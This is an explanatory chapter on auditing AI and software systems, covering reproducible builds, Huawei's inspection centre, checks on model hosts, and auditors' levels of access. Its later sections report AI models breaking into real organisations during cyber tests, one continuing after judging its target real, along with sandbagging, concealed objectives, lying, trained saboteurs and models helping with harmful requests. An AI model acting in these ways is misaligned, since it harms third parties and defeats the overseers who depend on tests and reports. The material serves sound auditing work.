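The code for a test is not evidence that anyone ran it. An engineer may have skipped the test to meet a deadline, or run it on an earlier version of the model. If the program sent a warning by email, the manager may never have opened it. Newman raised the same difficulty about heating, where the code shows what people can do with a system but not what they did. A reviewer also cannot predict from the training code how the model will behave, because the model learns its behaviour from data. She would still have to confirm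 that the laboratory used this code for the model it sells.

Most software companies keep a history of changes to their code, which a reviewer can check. It might show that someone raised a test's acceptable failure rate from 5% to 15% two days before a release. There could be a good explanation, such as a mistake in the original test, so she should ask to see the discussion that led to the change. She can also look for the files that the test saves each time it runs. If the folder for the latest release is empty, she should ask the engineers why before reading any more code.

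## Checking that the inspected system is the one in use

Suppose the supplier repairs the fault that the hospital's specialist found, in which a slow filter let replies through unchecked. She reads the new code and is satisfied. A week later, another patient receives an unchecked reply because nobody installed the new version on the server.

Source code shows what a program would do if someone ran it. The server runs a binary, the machine-readable program that engineers produce from source code in a process called a build. Even if the specialist finds no problems in the source code, she can't draw any conclusions from it about the service that patients use until she can connect that code to the binary on the server.

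### From source code to the running program

During a build, a compiler translates the supplier's source code into machine instructions. Other tools add components written by outsiders, and a script packages everything for the server. Someone who reads only the source would not notice if the script picked up an old copy of the filter that an engineer had left on the build machine, or if an intruder had altered the machine to add extra code to everything it builds.

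A reproducible build is a way of producing software such that anyone who repeats it from the same source gets an identical binary. The hospital could use one like this:

1. The supplier freezes one version of the source code and lists everything else the build needs, including the exact version of the compiler and of each outside component.
2. The supplier builds the program and computes the binary's fingerprint.
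3. The specialist builds the program from the same source on a clean machine that the supplier has never touched.
4. She computes the fingerprint of her own binary and compares the two.
5. The server reports the fingerprint of the program it is running, and she compares that as well.

The fingerprint, or hash, is a number computed from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a match is very strong evidence that the binaries are identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the difference could be a back door or only a date stored in the file.

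Dates cause many mismatches, since build tools often write the current time into the binary. Reproducible Builds (2019), a project that helps programmers remove such differences, listed some more unusual causes in its December report. One program came out differently depending on the order in which the computer listed its files, and another depending on the build machine's processor. The project aims to let several outsiders agree on whether someone has tampered with a build. Even a perfect match can still hide tampering, because if the supplier and the specialist both use the same tampered compiler, they will get the same bad binary.

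The fifth step is the hardest because a server that has been hacked or set up to deceive can report any fingerprint. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign the report. As the machine starts, a security chip takes the fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs. The chip combines each new fingerprint with its existing record and hashes the result, so the final value depends on everything the machine loaded and the order in which it loaded. The specialist sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the record and the number together. Without the random number, the supplier could show her a genuine signed record from last month.

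She still needs the reproducible build. Without it, she would have a genuine signature on a fingerprint that she can't connect to any source code, as the testers of Google's Gemini model did.

Attestation can also miss a setting that turns the dose filter off if the program reads its settings after the machine has started, so the chip has to record the settings too. A supplier with ten servers might also run the inspected program on only nine of them. The hospital can guard against this by having its own software refuse to connect to any server without the right signed record.

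If the supplier releases a new version every week, only a program can realistically repeat these checks each time. A hospital with a small budget could ask the supplier to log which version produced each reply, and have the specialist rebuild two versions of her choice each year.

### Who ran Huawei's inspection centre

British officials and Huawei spent about a decade trying to confirm that the source code being inspected matched the software running on equipment in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government, which was concerned about Huawei's role in the country's phone and internet networks.

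Huawei owned the centre, but it didn't control the inspections. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the 39 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chose which products to examine. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy, and other members came from Huawei, government departments and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. If the board's members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

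The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. For 2020 it found the arrangements sound overall, though Huawei had delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The firm did not assess the quality of the technical work or who could get into the centre's building and computers.

Huawei's ownership doesn't seem to have softened the findings. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and the board's members, including Huawei executives, agreed the annual reports unanimously. This is good evidence that an inspector paid by the supplier can still report problems if someone else controls the hiring and chooses what to inspect. A hospital has no intelligence agency to do this for it, and in 2020 a contractual matter limited even the NCSC's choice of products in practice.

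The centre also had a sensible rule for disclosing flaws. It told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but could delay giving Huawei the details if the flaw was of national importance. It used this exception in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020).

### Why the centre could offer only limited assurance

The centre first tried to match source code to Huawei's products in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the code for features that British phone companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide everything, and sent all the code again during 2017. Every new package contained more code than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*.

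The centre and Huawei then worked on four pilot products. By July 2018 they could rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment, from source code, but no British phone company could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. The centre accepted equivalent binaries even if they weren't identical, provided someone could explain the differences.

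The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes faults in Huawei's build process. Build machines that should have been clean contained source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The NCSC had little confidence that Huawei itself knew what was in a given build, and advised the company to design a new build process from scratch.

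| Year | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Oversight Board's view of Huawei's engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Shortcomings had exposed new risks |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | No material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited improvements |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement |

The pandemic explains much of the drop in evaluations in 2020. The eight matches in 2019 were real progress, but Huawei achieved them through a special project for Britain instead of changing how it normally built software, so the NCSC doubted they would last. The four British phone companies were also using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station that year. The centre had to analyse each version, because a clean result for one was little evidence that the others were clean.

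The code was poor. In 2018 the centre compared two versions of Huawei's 4G base station, including their use of OpenSSL, a free component that handles encryption. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial ones. An engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find every copy. The newer version had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

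The centre also counted how often the base station used old data-copying commands that can overwrite the wrong part of memory. Huawei's own rules banned these commands. In the binary for one circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the commands for copying blocks of memory were unsafe, as were 22% of those for copying text. Some lines in the source code gave an unsafe command the name of a safe one, so a reviewer who trusted the names would have approved it. In this case, the binary was a more reliable guide than the source code to what the program did.

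The Oversight Board could give only limited assurance because in most cases the inspectors couldn't confirm that British networks ran the code they had read, and because that code was bad. Confirming a match would have solved only the first problem, since, as the board pointed out, connecting source to binary provides no assurance about the quality or security of either.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor basic engineering and did not believe that they came from interference by the Chinese state. The reports don't compare Huawei with other suppliers, and most suppliers have never had 39 vetted specialists reading their code, so it's hard to know how unusual these defects were.

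### Huawei's response and the end of the reports

Huawei had rejected many of these findings when the centre first wrote them up in 2016. In late 2018 it accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei argued that finding these problems showed the arrangement was working, and the board had said the same. The NCSC called the $2 billion a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had yet to specify, and a year later it still hadn't seen a credible plan.

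Huawei was much better at fixing individual faults. It dealt effectively with every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. But a repair in 2019 had added a command that switched off some of the product's protections, which suggests that nobody with a good understanding of security had checked the repair. A customer who only counts closed faults could easily conclude that a supplier has improved its practices when it has only followed instructions.

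American trade sanctions on Huawei from May 2019 also covered the centre and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027.

The annual reports on the centre have not been published since 2021, though work continued in Banbury, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since ended the oversight committee's work and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Outsiders can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise that, from December 2020, the centre would be able to match every official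 release sold to British phone companies to its source code.

### Checking companies that host a model

The owner of an AI model can fingerprint its weights, but it usually can't see what a company hosting the model has loaded onto its machines. The host may change the model to save on expensive hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts this to 500 gigabytes but can make the answers worse. The host may also get a setting wrong.

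The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, whose users complained about other companies' versions of its Kimi models, has a test for this called the K2 Vendor Verifier. It focuses on tool calls, which are a model's requests to run another program, such as one that looks up free appointments. The model must decide whether it needs the tool and then write the request in exactly the right format.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test in which the tester sends Moonshot's prompts to the host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One score is the share of tool calls with the right format. The other, called F1, measures how closely the two services agree on when to call a tool. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 100 prompts, the host does so on 90, and both do so on 80. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two services' counts, which is 160/190,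 or about 84%.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for the Kimi K2 Thinking model from 15 November 2025. Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service made 1,984, and another company's service, Fireworks, made 1,703. All the calls had the right format. Moonshot's benchmark for similarity was 73%. Moonshot presumably set it well below 100% because the model chooses its words partly at random, so even identical copies will disagree on some prompts.

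Two faithful copies would rarely differ by more than about 120 tool calls by chance, so the gap of 255 between Fireworks and Moonshot's standard service probably reflects a real difference, though not necessarily a serious one. If Fireworks called a tool only on prompts where Moonshot's service also did, its F1 score would be 93%.

A low score doesn't prove that the host is dishonest, either. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models. It recommends copies of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. A host that downloaded the model before the update could have the right weights and still score badly. The owner should ask for the host's settings before accusing it.

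Moonshot gives hosts early access so that they can test their systems before customers use a new model. It also works with the developers of vLLM and similar programs to fix the underlying faults. This is a good way to deal with honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could recognise the published prompts and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. EvalScope's version uses 2,000 prompts, half of Moonshot's full set. Moonshot could send unpublished prompts through an ordinary customer's account. If a host scored 90% on the public prompts and 65% on the private ones, Moonshot would have reason to ask for an explanation.

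### Comparing replies with a reference copy

Tool calls show only part of how a model behaves. The owner can also run a reference copy on its own machines and statistically compare that copy's replies with those of the copy in use.

Suppose the owner asks the reference copy and the host's copy to name a city 500 times each. The reference copy answers "Paris" 150 times and the host's copy 200 times. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the owner splits all 1,000 replies at random into two groups of 500, counts the "Paris" answers in each, and repeats this many times. Only about one split in 1,000 produces a gap of 50 or more, so chance is a poor explanation.

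The owner has to decide in advance how large a gap will count as a sign that the host has changed the model. If it chooses a gap that chance alone produces 5% of the time, it will wrongly accuse a faithful host in one test out of 20. Monthly tests then give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Setting the rate at one in 1,000 reduces this to about 1%, but the owner will then miss more of the hosts that have changed the model.

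Asking more questions helps with both problems. Suppose rounding the weights lowers a model's score on a maths test from 90% to 88%, and the owner accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. The owner would notice the drop only about 40% of the time with 1,000 questions for each copy, but about 94% of the time with 5,000. Some faults don't show up in short answers, so Moonshot includes a maths test with long ones.

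Calculations like these assume that two faithful copies differ only by chance, but different processors round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word in the output. A sensitive test could flag this as a fault, so the owner should first run its reference copy on several kinds of processor and ignore differences no larger than the ones it finds there.

A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is much harder to catch. If it does so with one request in ten, the gap in the "Paris" test shrinks from ten percentage points to one. The owner would need about 100 times as many replies, or 50,000 from each copy, to be equally confident. Attestation could show directly which weights the host has loaded, but only if the host agrees to it and has suitable hardware. Statistical tests can be run without permission, so the hospital could use them as well. It could save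 the assistant's replies to 200 harmless questions and repeat the questions each month. A sudden change in the replies would be a good reason to ask the supplier whether it had replaced the model.

### Tests that reached the open internet

In 2026 several AI laboratories found that some of their tests weren't running in the closed environment they had described to their models. The contractor Irregular builds simulated networks in which laboratories can safely test how well a model breaks into computers, and some of these networks were connected to the real internet.

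Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic said that its instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration involving Irregular had left a route to the internet open. It also called the cause a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the internet. Irregular had built all four, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

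Meta blamed Irregular more directly, saying that Irregular's misconfiguration gave Meta's model internet access and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's service (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a secure environment.

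On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Irregular later said it had told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the breaches in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four companies disclosed the breaches separately and that Google was last. A duty of confidentiality to its clients may explain Irregular's silence, but it wouldn't have helped anyone else whose systems were at risk. Irregular published its own review on 14 August. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the review did not give the number of Irregular's tests that had ended in an attack on a real system.

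According to the instructions for these tests, there was clearly no internet access, but an inspector would have had to check the machines themselves to know whether that was true. The simplest check is a small program that runs on the test machine before the model starts and tries to contact a harmless address that the laboratory controls. If the program reaches the address, the test doesn't begin.

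The laboratory needs to do this for every run, because checking a sample would probably miss the problem. An auditor who picked 100 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of including any of the six that ended in a break-in. The chance of finding an open connection would be somewhat higher if other runs also had one without causing harm, but an automatic check on every run takes little effort and doesn't depend on which runs are picked.

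A check at the start would not catch a model that later finds a way out of the test network. That happened in the separate attack on the AI company Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Someone also has to monitor the traffic leaving the network throughout the test, preferably from a machine that neither the model nor the contractor can change.

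A better-configured network would not settle how the models should behave either. Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since it had given the models false information. That is mostly fair, but one model eventually recognised that its target was probably real and carried on, while another stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its partners' infrastructure. The contracts should specify who closes the connection, who confirms that it's closed, and who gets the traffic records, since a "misunderstanding" suggests that each company thought the other was responsible. They also need a better deadline than the one in the draft claim for SpaceX, which gave Anthropic 72 hours from the first alert to warn the owner of an affected computer. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July after noticing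 suspicious transcripts, found the three break-ins the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It just met that deadline if the 72 hours began on 24 July, but missed it by about a day if they began on 23 July. The first break-in had happened in April, so a contract that also required an automatic alert for every outside connection could have started the 72 hours three months earlier.

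## Testing a model at different levels of access

The hospital's specialist has read the filter's code and confirmed that the server runs it. She still doesn't know what the language model behind the filter would write if the filter missed something, and she can't find out from the source code.

The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies numbers. It converts a patient's message into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in each layer of the model, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Then it picks a word and repeats the process. The code contains no rules about ibuprofen doses for toddlers. The same code could run a model that refuses to give doses and one that gives them freely, because the two would differ only in their weights. An auditor can't tell them apart by reading the weights either, because the file contains billions of numbers like 0.0173,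 and nobody can look at one and say which answers depend on it.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable for checking how a model behaves, but studying outputs would have been a slow way to find the timeout that let replies skip the hospital's filter.

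### Testing with the filters on and off

The hospital can start by typing questions into the finished assistant, as any patient could. Such tests work whatever technology the assistant uses, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, so the hospital could put the same questions to a competing product. They also require very little of the supplier. But Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how many questions a user can send may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics.

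Suppose the hospital asks 500 questions about doses and the model never gives a dose. If the supplier then switches the filter off and the model gives a dose about 200 times when asked again, the hospital learns that the filter was blocking those answers. If the model still gives none, the filter had nothing to block, so the hospital hasn't learned whether it works.

Some laboratories, including OpenAI, also give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no refusal training. When the normal version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester can't tell whether it is able to. The helpful-only version lets the tester find out, but it also gives an outsider a model that will help with almost anything. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it for a cyberattack.

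The table lists the access that laboratories reported giving outside testers in 2025. It uses data from the Future of Life Institute and, for Anthropic's timing, from Charnock and colleagues.

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version, no filters | Between two and three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Normal version, filters off | Between three and five weeks |
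| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version, no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version, no filters | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version of the model | A week or less |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. xAI did not name its testers, and none of these entries mentions output probabilities, retraining or access to weights.

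### What 3,000 clean answers prove

The hospital's nurses divided three by the number of clean replies to find the highest plausible failure rate. This works because if the assistant gave a dose in one reply in 1,000, each reply would have a 0.999 chance of being clean, and the chance of 3,000 clean replies in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so after 3,000 clean replies, the nurses can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

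If none of the 3,000 test replies contains a dose, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital that sends 20,000 replies a year could have 20 failures, and a laboratory whose model answers ten million questions could have 10,000. If one test reply does contain a dose, the limit rises to about one in 630.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the nurses write 30 questions and send each one 100 times, they get 3,000 replies but may learn about only 30 questions. If the model always handles a given question the same way, it could still fail on one question in ten.

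The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 questions were in English, but a tenth of users write in Spanish, and the assistant gives a dose in 2% of its Spanish replies. That would be 20,000 failures in ten million uses, twice the supposed maximum, even though the testers' arithmetic was right. People who want a dangerous answer also keep rewording their questions until something works, rather than choosing them at random, and they may then post the wording online.

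Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A model may behave differently in a test than in normal use. They also report that black-box tests are unreliable for finding deliberately planted flaws.

### Output probabilities

A tester who can see the probability of each word needs to ask far fewer questions. Suppose the model has a 0.2% chance of starting its answer to a certain question with a dose. A tester who can only read the replies would have to ask the question about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once, while one who can see the probabilities would find the 0.2% the first time she asks.

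To find the probability of a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its words. If three words in a row have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the model will write that phrase 2% of the time. But she can only check phrases she thinks of, and there are thousands of ways to word a dose.

The risk for the owner is that someone will use the probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design. OpenAI has accepted this risk in the past, according to Charnock and colleagues.

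### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Testers use it to find out what the model could do if someone tried to remove its safeguards. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or that someone might steal. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training.

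Testers can fine-tune a model on the owner's servers, so the weights never leave. But the testers then have a set of examples that removes the model's safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues classify this access as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box, which is another reason for a contract to list the access it covers.

Testers can also use fine-tuning to check whether a model is doing worse on tests than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests, and a second team of three or four people had to identify those two. In the first round, the second team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their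 internal computations, but not retrain them. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three that were not sandbagging.

In the second round, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Fine-tuning was more useful than this score suggests. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question brought both sandbagging models up to full performance. But the same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The test involved only one team and five models, so the exact scores don't mean much. Still, a customer who mainly wants to know how capable a model is, rather than whether it was hiding anything,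 has good reason to ask for fine-tuning.

### Weights and internal computations

White-box access lets testers record the numbers inside a model while it answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this helps to catch lies. They used transcripts from four public models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In some transcripts, the model had followed an instruction to lie about whether a statement was true. The researchers trained small programs to tell the lies from the honest replies, first using only the text, then adding a summary of the word probabilities, and then adding the numbers from more and more of the model's layers.

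A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Access to the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any layers, detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With access to a single layer, they scored 0.92 when trained on 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000.

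Even 0.98 may not be enough if lies are rare. A detector that good might catch 93% of lies and wrongly flag 7% of honest replies. If ten of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag about nine of them along with about 700 honest replies, and someone would have to read every flagged reply.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. Even with all the layers and transcripts, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Detectors that had only the text and the word probabilities did slightly better on it than those with access to the layers. An auditor looking for a form of deception that nobody has recorded before should therefore expect white-box detectors to score well below 0.98.

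Internal access also helped in an experiment on detecting whether a company reports its model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models that answer yes or no, and simulated a developer who sometimes replaces the answer to one question with the answer to another. Detectors given only the yes or no did no better than chance. Adding the raw number behind each answer and three internal layers raised their average score to about 0.69. Faking all the numbers that should have produced a yes would be much harder for a dishonest company than changing a no to a yes.

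Internal computations can also provide evidence that a model doesn't have a certain fault. Casper and colleagues discuss the worry that a model panders to its users' politics. If a detector can't identify a user as conservative or liberal from the model's internal numbers, the model is less likely to be pandering. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the detector might be too weak, but a tester who only reads replies can't get it at all.

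White-box access is the riskiest kind for the owner. Casper and colleagues warn that testers who can't copy the weights could still reconstruct them from some combinations of internal numbers, so the owner needs a way to object to particular requests. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a company's private model.

### Training data and the hidden objective

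With access to the training data, testers can check whether the model was trained on the questions in a safety test and trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked child-abuse material and other harmful content in widely used public datasets.

Owners have several reasons to withhold their training data. A competitor could copy how they select and clean it, and a publisher might find its articles in it and sue. According to Charnock and colleagues, no leading AI company appears to have given evaluators more than general information about its training data, such as which topics the company excluded.

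In the best-known experiment on access, Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a model in 2025 to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high marks in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model questions did not.

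This is decent evidence that deeper access helps, but one unsuccessful team is a small sample, and it may just have been unlucky. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. If the data includes the documents that taught the model its objective, a team could find them with a good search, without looking at the weights.

### Searching for hidden behaviours in 56 models

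Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the investigation thousands of times. They trained each copy of a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or inventing sources on AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

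The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

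For some of the tools, they also supplied a helper, a second AI model that wrote many different inputs at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs internal access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
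| Any of these three tools without a helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reading automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Most of them still need more than an ordinary chat window, because customers using a finished product usually can't write the beginning of the model's reply or send the model raw text. A supplier could allow both with little risk to its weights, so this access is worth asking for.

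The five white-box tools, which used the models' internals, helped with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. The agent did worst on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. Its success rate on that group averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

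One of the 14 behaviours was giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise. The white-box tools didn't help the agent find it, and ordinary chat rarely helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A hospital could easily miss a fault like this if it affected only patients who mentioned a certain insurer.

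The agent often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have continued raw text without a helper, it never tried. When it had the automated test conversations to read, it relied on them too heavily and missed behaviours that it would normally have found by chatting with the model. An audit report should therefore describe how the testers used their access as well as what access they had, since mentioning only the access could be misleading.

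These results don't contradict the experiment by Marks and his colleagues. The agent never had the training data, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the models' internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours added by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

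Anthropic has reported better results with its own auditing methods on easier cases. Its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired a person with an automated agent. The pair identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal what they did, so the result supports only the title's claim about overt saboteurs.

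### Trading access for questions and time

Goyal and colleagues studied when testers can make up for limited access by asking more questions or using more computing power. They trained detectors with every combination of access, number of questions and detector size, then drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well. Where a line slopes, testers can use more of one resource to make up for having less of another.

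How much internal access helped depended on the claim being tested. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups of people on average. Asking more questions generally reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, and using a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because a large enough set of answers shows the difference between two averages. A hospital that wants to know whether the assistant offers Spanish speakers later appointments should use its bargaining power to get permission to send thousands of test messages, not to get access to the weights.

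Asking more questions did little to make up for limited access when detecting lies, except with one of the four language models. Detectors that used only the text scored from 0.78 to 0.91 depending on the model, so a rule about access that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another. The experiments covered only three tasks, two of them with tiny models, so the numbers are not a reliable guide to how much each level of access would help in other audits.

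Charnock and colleagues propose three standard packages, called Access Levels. At the first level, testers can switch the filters on and off, use helpful-only versions of the model, and see its written reasoning and a list of its safeguards. The second level adds probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed description of the company's own tests. The third adds the model's internal computations, a breakdown of its training data and the full reports of internal tests. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already offer the second level. The name resembles the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, but an Access Level only describes what testers receive, so testers at any level could still do a poor job.

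Time limits what testers can do with any of these packages. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations, far longer than testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents are of little use without time to read them, but access to the model's output probabilities can help because each question then yields more information.

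The company may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the testers may end up testing a version that nobody will ever use. The testers should save a few hundred unused questions for the version the company releases.

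## When rival laboratories test each other's models

Many of the people who are best at testing large language models work for the companies that build them. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other's researchers test their models for bad behaviour, and both companies published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own. Both companies have since released several newer generations of models, so the results can't be used to judge the models they sell now.

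### The tests of summer 2025

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on sale. The testers used the API, which lets other companies' programs send text to a model and receive its replies. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for the tests. OpenAI's testers could also read the reasoning Claude wrote before answering, but Anthropic's testers couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so they left out the tests that depended on it.

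For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude Opus 4 without refusal training invent situations and play the user, starting from 250 short instructions. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 conversations of 80 messages.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests. When their opening instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on attacking sporting events, usually after a simple, direct request. In one conversation, the simulated user worked for an investment firm that wanted higher fees from a risk-averse 68-year-old widow. GPT-4.1 proposed putting 55% of her money into shares, including leveraged funds, and cryptocurrency, and calculated that the firm's annual fees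 would rise from about 1% of her money to around 3%. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious.

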